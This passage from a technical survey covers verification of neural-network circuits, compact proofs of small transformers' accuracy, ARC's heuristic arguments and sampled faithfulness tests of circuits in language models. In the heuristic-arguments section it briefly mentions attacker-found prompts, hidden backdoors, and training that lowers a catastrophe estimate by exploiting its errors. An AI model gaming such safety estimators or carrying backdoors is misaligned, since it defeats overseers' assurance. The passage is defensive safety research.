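The certified regions are very small. For digits, each pixel can change by up to 0.01. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is about 2.5 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. For traffic signs, the limit is 0.001, or about a quarter of one level. The region around a stored traffic sign image therefore contains no other image that such a file could represent.

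The method's advantage soon disappeared as the regions grew. With a limit of 0.05 on the digits, none of the sampled circuits was robust, and the certified circuits grew to 28.8 neurons on average and took 1,700 seconds. At most 25 neurons could matter, because the requirement concerned only the correct class's logit, which the nine output neurons for the other digits cannot affect. The verifier must therefore have failed to certify some harmless removals, which partly explains the circuits' size.

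The choice of output requirement matters just as much. Hadad and colleagues tried three on the digit network, with the limit back at 0.01:

| Requirement | Sampled circuit: size | Sampled: robust | Certified circuit: size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class's logit changes by at most 2 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Correct class keeps half its lead over the runner-up | 5.2 | 73.0% | 12.0 |
| Every logit changes by at most 4 | 25.6 | 6.0% | 28.1 |

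Only the last requirement would let a developer conclude that an arbitrary safety property of the circuit also holds for the network, as long as an allowed output exceeds the forbidden one by more than 8 in the circuit. But to meet this requirement, the circuit needs most of the network, 28 of its 34 neurons.

None of these proofs shows that the output is correct or safe. If the network misclassifies an image somewhere in the region, a faithful circuit may reproduce the mistake. The proofs also do not cover other images of the same digit, since a 7 in someone else's handwriting lies far outside the region around the chosen 7s.

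### Patching and the lower bound on size

Hadad and colleagues also found circuits by patching with zeros and with averages (mean patching), then checked those circuits against every patch that images near the reference image could produce.

| Dataset | Zero patching: robust | Mean patching: robust | Certified circuit: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 17.0 of 34 | 715 s |
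| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.6 of 72 | 5,409 s |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 34.3 of 48 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.4 of 8 | 176 s |

The percentages exclude circuits that the verifier could not decide on in time, which were 31% of the cases on CIFAR-10. The certified circuits on MNIST were smaller than those from zero patching, which had 20 neurons on average. This is not very surprising, because the certified patches come from images almost identical to the reference image. If the patching region shrank to the reference image alone, the patches would restore the original activations and even an empty circuit would pass. One run in the minimality experiments returned an empty circuit. Patches from a different image, or from a different prompt in a language model, are a much harder test.

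The minimality experiments used 50 single digit images and required both kinds of robustness. The researchers computed the lower bound on circuit size from blocking sets of up to three neurons. No circuit was smaller than this bound, and some matched it. In some runs, the smallest set containing at least one neuron from every known blocking set was a faithful circuit. These results are encouraging for the deletion procedure, but the bound depends on faithfulness being monotone, which is doubtful for a network with several layers.

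### Why attention loosens the bounds

The same joined model could in principle contain a transformer, but attention is much harder to bound than a ReLU, which is two straight lines. An attention head computes its scores by multiplying one set of activations by another, and both depend on the input. Suppose the two factors are 1 + x and 1 − x, with x between −0.5 and 0.5. Each factor lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so a verifier that bounds them separately gets a range of 0.25 to 2.25 for the product. The product is actually 1 − x², which stays between 0.75 and 1.

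Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A verifier that bounds each weight separately loses this constraint. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights, which lie in the ranges 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4. Based on these ranges alone, the first two weights could both be 0.5, so the verifier cannot prove that the head attends most to the first token. But the three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the head does attend most to the first token.

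*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to bound a head's weighted sum from only a range for each score, and proves that no method can get a tighter bound from the same information. This improved results on small image models with attention. Further gains have to come from tracking how the scores depend on each other and on the values they weight. Any remaining looseness widens the ranges that the next layer's multiplication and softmax start from. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) concludes that transformer verification "remains at a very early stage".

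### How large a transformer verifiers can handle

The annual VNN-COMP competition gives a fairly objective record because the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won, finding a proof or a counterexample for 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

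The benchmark devoted to transformers dates from 2023. It has two image classifiers, with two and three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and the task is to determine whether the label stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255. Other networks in the competition are much larger. One image classifier without attention has 138 million parameters, and a benchmark of image generators, some of which use transformer layers, includes networks with up to 68 million. But only five input numbers vary in the generator problems, so parameter count alone is a poor measure of difficulty.

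The competition's text benchmark is closer to a safety application. It concerns users who ask a chatbot whether it is human, and users who ask for medical advice. A large model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, that takes the list as input. The proof does not cover the large model, so a rephrased question is outside the guarantee if any of its 30 numbers falls outside the range chosen for that number.

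Zhang and colleagues asked whether the most-attended token of an attention head in GPT-2 (124 million parameters) stays the same when all the input embeddings vary slightly. In the first layer, their method certified 70.2% of cases, close to the 72.7% in which an attack found no counterexample. In the second layer, it certified 47.9%, while the attack found no counterexample in 78.1%. The standard CROWN method certified only 0.2% in that layer. On a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, their method certified 41.1% of second-layer cases and took about 45 minutes per input.

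Developers can use these certificates to correct an interpretation. Earlier researchers had labeled two first-layer heads "duplicate-token heads" because both attend to an earlier copy of a repeated word. At the smallest radius, Zhang and colleagues certified one head on all 60 test prompts and the other on only one prompt. A developer should therefore not assume that the two heads are interchangeable, although the failed certificates don't prove that the second head is unstable.

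The results beyond the first layer are not strict proofs, because they depend on an error term that the researchers estimated by sampling and then multiplied by a safety factor. The same applies to their end-to-end test, in which GPT-2's next token stayed ahead of its 19 closest alternatives on 45 of 50 inputs, and ahead of the whole vocabulary on 20. Most of these tests also used a radius of only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest embedding of another token, so the region contains no prompt except the original one.

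*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies the joined-network idea to learned features. Many explanations of language models describe a sparse replacement network, which imitates part of a layer using features that people can label. Ladner and Althoff subtract the replacement's output from the original's and use a verifier to bound the difference. For GPT-2, they found substantial gaps at every layer, with larger gaps in later layers. Attacks also found large differences there, so loose bounds were not the only cause of the gaps.

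Each check covers one layer and starts from a set built around the hidden states of sampled paraphrases, without proving that every paraphrase leads to a state in that set. Proofs for successive layers could be combined if each layer's possible outputs fitted inside the next layer's verified region, but for the replacement network the researchers studied most closely, at layer 6, the region was still about five times too small. The researchers also report verifying single-layer replacements for Llama 3.2 1B.

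| Source | Model size | What the check covers | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues, digits | 10,479 | circuit against whole network | pixel changes of 0.01 |
| Ladner and colleagues, transformers | 68,000–76,000 | label of the whole network | pixel changes of 1/255 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 124 million | one head's top token | less than a tenth of the way to another token |
| Ladner and Althoff | 124 million | one layer's replacement network | around sampled paraphrases |

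The largest open-weight language models have about a trillion parameters, roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 and 13 million times as many as the competition's larger transformer. They accept prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, whereas Zhang and colleagues used eight-token inputs for their second-layer test on GPT-2. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every text up to the length limit. Inspecting the model's internals can avoid this, but the paper argues that the verifier still needs a domain with a compact description, such as the texts that fit a fixed grammar.

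### Designs that are easier to verify

Developers can also change the model to make it easier to verify. The competition's transformers use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by a number that depends on the current input, whereas batch normalisation uses fixed numbers after training, so a verifier can treat it as a linear step. The designers also kept the models shallow and trained them on adversarial examples. The resulting networks label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

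Certified training goes further by optimizing a network for tight bounds. Ladner and colleagues describe a convolutional network trained this way that classifies 83.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and, for 66.0%, is proven to keep the same label when pixels change by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for the same design fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. The proofs are still slow to compute. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of images for the first network and 14.3% for a wider version.

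Ladner and Althoff retrained a replacement network instead of the language model, and this reduced the proved gap at layer 6 by about 90%. But the explanation remained fragile. Of the 20 strongest features on a sentence, the verifier could prove that only two or three would stay among the strongest throughout the region.

Another option is a Lipschitz constraint, which limits how fast the output can change as the embeddings change. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this suits language models badly. Distances between embeddings do not correspond neatly to differences between texts, and the constraint prevents the sharp attention needed to follow rules exactly. The bounds also multiply across layers, so if each of 24 layers can enlarge a change by a factor of 1.5, the whole model can enlarge it by a factor of nearly 17,000.

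### Whether the method will grow with verifiers

Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, but say their method will apply more widely "as verification methods continue to scale". Some evidence supports this, since verifiers can now handle some very large image networks and researchers have certified properties of individual GPT-2 heads. Better tools may also arrive faster than before. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, scored 97% as much as the winner, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

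A faster tool must also give correct answers. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check, and a safety assurance would need such proofs too.

For transformers, the main obstacle is the amount of computation each check requires. Checks on the digit network took about 18 seconds per neuron. At that rate, one pass through the 36,864 MLP neurons in GPT-2 would take nearly eight days, which would be feasible for a developer. But each check would take longer on GPT-2, because the verifier would have to bound all the attention layers in both the whole model and a circuit of similar size joined to it.

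Better verifiers would also help with larger regions, where some components stay in the circuit only because a check timed out. But they cannot remove components that the behaviour needs. When every logit of the digit network had to stay within 4 of its original value, the sampling method kept 25.6 of the 34 neurons, even though it used no verifier and had to match the network on only three images.

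## Proofs about small transformers

General verifiers bound each part of a network without using any knowledge of what that part does. Someone who has worked out the network's algorithm might be able to prove the same property with far less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on small transformers. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms that trained networks have learned.)

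### From an explanation to a bound

Gross and colleagues write a program that reads a model's weights and returns a number. They prove once, by ordinary mathematics, that for any model with the same architecture, this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular model then completes a proof that its accuracy is at least the number returned.

A program that always returns 0 is valid and requires no computation, but its bound is useless. A program that runs the model on every input returns the exact accuracy but requires the most computation. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high bound with little computation. A false explanation lowers the bound but cannot make the guarantee false, because the program does not assume the explanation is true.

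The program sets every part of the model that the explanation leaves out to its most damaging value, which Gross and colleagues call a "pessimal ablation". This is closer to a sufficient reason than ordinary patching is, because it shows that the explained parts guarantee the right answer whatever values the other parts take within their proved limits.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

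The models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1. On the input 10, 12, 13, 5, the head therefore gives about 76% of its attention to 13, 22% to 12 and 2% to 10. It copies the numbers in these proportions, so 13 gets the highest logit. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, which carries the last number to the output, bypassing the attention head.

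The brute-force proof uses none of this structure and runs the model on every input, which takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A second proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. To show that the model is right on 10, 12, 13, 5, we only need to check two simpler inputs: 10, 10, 13, 5 and 12, 12, 13, 5. Multiplying 13's lead over a rival by the total of the unnormalised attention weights gives a sum with one term for each number in the input. If we ignore position, the sum for the original input is exactly the average of the sums for the two simpler ones, so if 13 wins on both, it also wins on the original.

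The program therefore only needs to consider inputs with at most three different numbers. There are at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations of these numbers, and the program assumes the worst order for each. This "cubic" proof takes about 34 million operations, or about two for every possible input, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

To run in less than cubic time, the program has to avoid checking three numbers together. It treats all numbers well below the largest as one group and assumes the worst member. It also bounds the direct path separately, using the worst possible last number. Adding separate worst cases can make the bound much too low. Suppose one term is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, while another is 10 ± 1 when y = 0 and 0 ± 1 when y = 1. Their sum is never below 9, but their separate minimums add up to −1 because they occur at different values of y. Moving the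 second term's average for each y into the first term changes the minimums to 10 and −1, which brings the bound back to 9. Without this step, the average bound from the basic sub-cubic proof falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores and direct path | 2 million | 61.0% |
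| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of both | 2 million | 28.3% |

The last three proofs require about the same amount of computation on models this small, but as models get larger, the amount grows more slowly for some of these proofs than for others. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all and checked the method on another 604 models that take different numbers of inputs.

Understanding the network clearly reduced the computation needed for the guarantee. The cubic proof took about four million times less computation than brute force, and its bound was less than five percentage points lower. The saving would be greater on longer inputs. With 20 numbers, brute force would have to check about 10³⁶ inputs, while the cubic proof would need only about 25 times more computation than before, though its bound might not stay as high. Returns fell quickly, however, as a further 16-fold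 reduction in computation lowered the bound by another 25 points.

Gross and colleagues also measured how much of each model's behaviour a proof leaves unexplained, by counting the numbers one would still have to fill in after accepting the explanation. Brute force leaves about a billion, one for each of the 64 logits on every input. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the proofs that need less computation leave between 4,000 and 8,000. Within this last group, the bound tended to be tighter on models that fitted the explanation better.

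An accuracy bound allows errors, so it is weaker than a claim that some output never occurs. But the cubic program identifies the inputs on which it has proved the model right. A system that answered only on those inputs would never give a wrong answer.

### Why small errors can ruin a bound

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless error. An explanation never matches the weights exactly, and the parts it leaves out look like noise. These parts may have almost no effect in practice, but a proof has to allow that their effects could all add up in the same harmful direction.

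Suppose the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 10, and the explanation leaves out 1,000 neurons, each of which can shift the lead by at most 0.05. In the worst case, together they reduce it by 50, so the proof fails. If the shifts were independent and as likely to be positive as negative, they would mostly cancel, and the typical total would be at most 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.6. The model would then be very reliable, even though a worst-case bound could not prove it.

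Worst-case errors also multiply from layer to layer, as Lipschitz bounds do, so even a small error in an early layer can make the final bound too loose to be useful.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem inside a single attention head. The table of attention scores for every pair of numbers is the product of several weight matrices. The table is almost perfectly simple because its main pattern, that larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times stronger than the next. Each matrix also has a simple approximation with a small error. But when the researchers combined the worst cases of these errors, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that computation.

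They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to build up. If so, understanding the main algorithm better would not fix the bound. A developer might instead retrain the model to shrink the leftover parts, but the proof would then apply only to the retrained model.

### Networks that learned arithmetic

Compact proofs can also settle disagreements about how a network works. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two reorderings of five objects. There are 120 reorderings, and so 14,400 possible inputs. Earlier researchers had given two accounts of how such networks work, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third that includes parts of both.

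Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is so symmetric that its correct answer leads by the same margin on every input, and one run is enough to find it. The program then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than that bound, the real network must be right.

Over 100 trained networks, this took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The program proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. It proved nothing for about half of the 100, and many of those did not fit the explanation. A program based on one of the older accounts, the "coset" explanation, gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy every time.

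Proponents of the coset explanation had intervened on a network's activations and found nothing that contradicted it. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which they knew the explanation could not hold, and the results again seemed to support it. A high bound is therefore much stronger support for an explanation than a successful intervention. Wu and colleagues do not claim that a low bound refutes an explanation, since a bound of 0% may only mean that someone turned a partly correct explanation into a proof with needlessly loose estimates.

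*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to an MLP inside a transformer. The transformer has one layer and adds two numbers modulo 59, which means it subtracts 59 from any sum of 59 or more. Earlier work had shown that such models turn numbers into angles and that the MLP doubles an angle, but had checked the doubling only by trying every input.

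Yip and colleagues found that the 512 neurons approximate an integral, the area under a curve, in the way a student might do it with narrow rectangles. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, the integral is:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full circle and k is one of a few frequencies that the model has learned. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The result is largest when a + b − c is 0 or 59, so the correct answer gets the highest logit. For 40 + 30, for example, the sum is 70 and the winning answer is 11.

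The program bounds the error of this approximation from the weights, without running through the 3,481 inputs. The proved limit on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was between 0.03 and 0.05. The program could not take account of how gaps and overlaps between the rectangles partly cancel, so structureless error again explains much of the difference. The result bounds the error in one step of the computation, not the model's accuracy. Yip and colleagues trained 151 models, and 100 fitted the main pattern well enough for the full analysis.

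These networks are tiny, and nobody has applied the method to a real language model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compare four interpretability methods and consider compact proofs a promising way to evaluate explanations, but they say that getting useful bounds on much larger models is an open problem. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that compact proofs and verifier-based circuit discovery still work only on small models.

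### Replacing circuits with programs

One can also write an explanation as a short program and prove things about the program. Somani's *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026) does this for circuits that OpenAI extracted from a transformer. Somani trains a tiny ReLU network to match the circuit on every text in a bounded domain, typically texts of five to ten tokens from a small alphabet. A search then builds candidate programs from counters, switches and similar parts, and a solver tries to prove that a candidate agrees with the tiny network on the whole domain.

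Somani later reported results for two tasks. For brackets, the solver proved that a compact program was correct throughout the domain. For quotation marks, the program agreed with every example used to choose it, but the solver found a three-token text on which the program picked a double quotation mark and the circuit picked a single one. This counterexample is a good demonstration of what a solver adds to testing. The proof concerns the tiny network. Its guarantee applies to the circuit only because the two match on every text in the domain, and it does not cover the rest of the transformer.

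Somani also replaced some of the attention heads in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters with programs. Further training restored the model's performance, but the model learned to do the task without using the programs. Somani had to change the training objective to make the model depend on them. So even in a model this small, a program that correctly describes a behaviour is not necessarily the one the model uses.

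Programs can make it possible to prove claims about texts of any length. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) work with C-RASP, a simple language that theorists designed to express what transformers can compute. Its programs count how often something has occurred so far in a text. A C-RASP program for balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets, and accepts the text if the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and the final counts are equal.

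Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems, and check them with an existing verifier, Kind2. They can prove, for example, that two programs accept exactly the same texts. The general problem is undecidable, so no method can do this for every pair of programs, but theirs often works.

They tested the method on 18 artificial languages. Given a correct but unnecessarily complicated program, their tool searches for a simpler one and uses Kind2 to check whether the two are equivalent. Each counterexample guides the next attempt. The tool found a proved simplification for 15 of the languages within five minutes. When it had to learn from examples while satisfying a partial specification, it succeeded on 11. The balanced-bracket task shows why the proofs matter. A program learned from examples alone misclassified 0.5% of new texts. In the simplification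 test, the tool needed 21 rounds to find a program that Kind2 could prove equivalent to the specification.

Jiang and colleagues learned their programs from examples, not from a trained transformer, so their proofs do not apply to any model's weights. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* describes work in which researchers rewrite a trained transformer as a program and use interventions to isolate a small part that is sufficient. They have recovered readable programs from small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, but interventions do not prove that the program and the model agree on every input. A developer who wanted a guarantee about the model would still need to prove that agreement, and structureless error would be an obstacle there too.

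### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggest giving up worst-case bounds and relying on what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has been developing this idea under the name "heuristic arguments". A heuristic argument estimates a network's behaviour from its weights, treating quantities as independent unless there is a known reason they are not.

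In the earlier example, 1,000 unexplained neurons could shift a lead of 10 by up to 50, so a worst-case proof can't establish that the lead holds. If we assume that the neurons' effects are independent and equally likely to help or harm, the chance that they overturn the lead is less than one in a billion. Showing this by testing would take about three billion trials without a failure.

Heuristic methods can also replace sampling for simpler quantities. If a neuron applies ReLU to an input that follows the standard bell curve, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this by sampling to within about 0.001 would take roughly 340,000 samples. In a very wide layer with random weights, each input to the next layer is a sum of many small contributions, so it also roughly follows a bell curve. One can therefore compute averages and variances layer by layer without running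 the network on any input. More precise versions also track how the values depart from a bell curve.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* says that in 2025 the organisation adopted the goal of understanding network outputs better than random sampling allows. The talk *Low probability estimation* states the conjecture behind this goal, the "matching sampling principle", which is that one should be able to estimate anything from the network's structure at least as well as by sampling. According to the talk, methods that use the model's internals have already beaten simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs.

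The clearest recent result is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which shows in theory and in experiments that a method without samples can be substantially more efficient for wide, untrained networks with random weights. In another 2026 post, the Alignment Research Center reports fairly general methods that are competitive with sampling for estimating averages of random products. Neither result concerns a trained language model, and training is likely to create dependence between neurons that random weights lack.

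The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an ambitious plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The plan would help with failures too rare to appear in any feasible test.

But an estimate can be wrong without anyone noticing. If a prompt makes all 1,000 neurons push in the same direction, the lead of 10 disappears, and an attacker may search for such a prompt. A hidden backdoor would have the same effect. Training a model to lower the estimate is also risky, because it rewards changes that lower the estimate only by exploiting its errors. ARC's plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate under such training. A very low estimate would be useful evidence about ordinary use, but it could not prove that an unwanted behaviour is impossible.

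### AI-written proofs

In most of this work, people devised the proof strategies for one small network at a time. AI systems may soon do this much faster by writing many bounding programs, fitting them to each new version of a model and discarding those with poor bounds.

The system could write its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean would check once that a bounding program is valid, and the developer would then only have to run the program on each model. Because the checker accepts only valid steps, the developer would not have to trust the system that wrote the proof.

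Easier search for proofs helps only where a proof of feasible length exists. A true claim about a language model might not have one. Feng and Stiller's theorem implies that some safe models have no short certificate unless NP equals coNP. Structureless error gives a more practical reason for doubt, since the only way to show that a billion small errors never add up to a large one may be to calculate their combined effect on an enormous number of cases. An AI system might find structure that people have missed, or redesign the model so that less of it needs explaining, but neither has happened yet for a model of useful size.

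AI-written proofs also leave the specification to people. "The output is the largest of the four numbers" is clear and fits on one line, but no comparable statement exists for "the model never gives dangerous help". An AI system could propose candidates and search for harmful texts that each one misses, but Lean can only check that a proof establishes the given statement. People still have to decide whether that statement covers the harm they want to prevent.

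## Sampled tests of circuits in language models

No verifier can yet compare a circuit with a whole language model over a useful range of prompts, so researchers run both on a sample of prompts and compare the results. Most of these tests use narrow tasks with one correct next token. A common task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which a text such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary". The circuits usually consist of attention heads, MLP blocks and the connections between them, called edges.

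In this work, "faithful" usually describes an average. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies how language models close brackets, counts a circuit as faithful if its average score on the test set is at least 0.9. A circuit could meet this standard by matching the model perfectly on nine prompts out of ten and failing completely on the tenth.

### Statistical tests of six published circuits

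Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random example, the circuit and the whole model should be about equally likely to score higher. The tolerance was 0.1, so the circuit should win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the rest of the network's score should carry no information about the whole model's score.
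- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, and these behaved as expected. The other four came from trained transformers. The induction circuit, which continues a phrase the way it continued earlier in the text, passed the independence and minimality tests. A circuit that completes Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The IOI circuit and a circuit that picks a year later than a given year, both from GPT-2, passed none of the tests.

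The IOI and later-year circuits were still more faithful than random subgraphs containing 90% of the model. But many of their edges were unnecessary, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% from the IOI circuit and 50% from the later-year circuit with little effect.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it sounds. Both tests assume that the circuit is good and reject it only if there is enough evidence against it, so a circuit is more likely to pass when the sample is small. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the two tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also counts how often the circuit beats the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that was slightly better on half the examples and far worse on the other half would pass. A safety assurance needs a test that assumes the circuit and the model differ until the data show that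 they agree.

### The patching method can decide the result

To run a circuit alone, researchers have to replace the rest of the network with something. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* cites a 2024 finding by Miller and colleagues that the choice of replacement can change faithfulness scores substantially. Niels and Iván, who analysed the standard circuit metrics on toy examples, point out that this can happen when components have the same non-zero value on every test prompt.

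Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, on two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. This is the usual evidence that a group of neurons matters. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were typically about 2.5 in size and differed from their average by only about 0.1. The answer depended on a steady signal from these neurons, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

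The choice of patch values also affects which circuit a search finds. ACDC, a widely used method, removes edges that have little effect when patched. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran it on the IOI task in GPT-2 with one fixed threshold. The circuits averaged 353 edges when the patches came from other prompts and 2,195 when the patches were zeros.

Some circuits work with only one kind of patch. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports a circuit with 0.43% of the model's edges that scored 0.95 for faithfulness when the patches came from specially matched prompts, but did poorly when they were zeros or averages. The paper offers a reasonable explanation, which is that zeros and averages often create states the model never normally reaches. The circuit may still describe what happens on ordinary prompts, but it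 is not a sufficient reason under any definition that lets the other components take arbitrary values.

Researchers must also decide which connections to keep. Many keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A reported score means little without these details. A developer who tries several methods and reports the best score has not tested the circuit fairly.

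### Whether one circuit covers a whole task

Even with a fixed patching method, a circuit found on some examples may not describe how the model handles others. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each number. For each type, Sun measured how much every edge in the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B contributed to the answer.

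The problem types fell into about five families, with similar edge rankings within each. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number, and the model's accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20% between the two, although order doesn't matter in addition. A developer who tested a circuit only on the first kind of problem could easily overestimate how well it explains the second.

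However, different circuits do not always perform different computations. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Every circuit was for copying a sequence, but the tokens ranged from rare to common. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, yet they worked on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on the same group also gave different edges, so much of the variation came from the search. Sun's families are more convincing evidence of different computations because they match differences in accuracy.

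In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits built from units of two sizes, on six tasks and five models. They measured how much of each prompt's circuit belonged to a shared task circuit, which consisted of the units found in the circuits of at least half the prompts. They also compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing another task's.

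| Units | Typical share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | Does removal mainly damage that task? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | no |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | yes |

For circuits made of heads and blocks, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Heads and blocks are too coarse for removing a harmful behaviour, because removing them also damages harmless abilities. Individual neurons are not well suited to this either, because the shared circuit leaves out most of the neurons that the search picks for any single prompt. Li and Subramani's conclusions held when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

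### Faster searches

Testing every edge separately is slow, so many researchers use approximations. The most common ones score all the edges at once using gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which records activations during ordinary runs, without interventions, and uses regression to find a few earlier components that predict each later one.

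On 17 benchmark tasks with known circuits, CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-IG, a leading gradient method, averaging 3.16 errors per circuit against 2.98. It was also faster, taking 16 seconds per task instead of 49. However, 81% of its errors were missing edges, and a missing edge could be part of another route to a harmful output. Its regression is not designed to reproduce the model's behaviour, so a developer has to test that separately.

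Fast methods can disagree badly. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units they share divided by the number in at least one of them. For the same task, circuits from EAP-IG and another fast method had an overlap of 0.23 for heads and blocks and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had a higher overlap, 0.56 for heads and blocks. *Failure by Interference* reports that fast approximations did not produce circuits with reasonable faithfulness on its task. Such methods are much less useful as evidence by themselves than for proposing candidates to a verifier, where a bad candidate would only waste time.

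### Models trained to have small circuits

Developers can also train a model to have smaller circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero, so each neuron had few connections.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model with the same overall performance. The quotation circuit had only nine edges and did the task almost perfectly when the researchers fixed everything else at its average value. Removing the circuits from the models severely damaged performance.

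*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for explanations of single weights and finds them for a substantial share of the non-zero weights, far more than in ordinary models.

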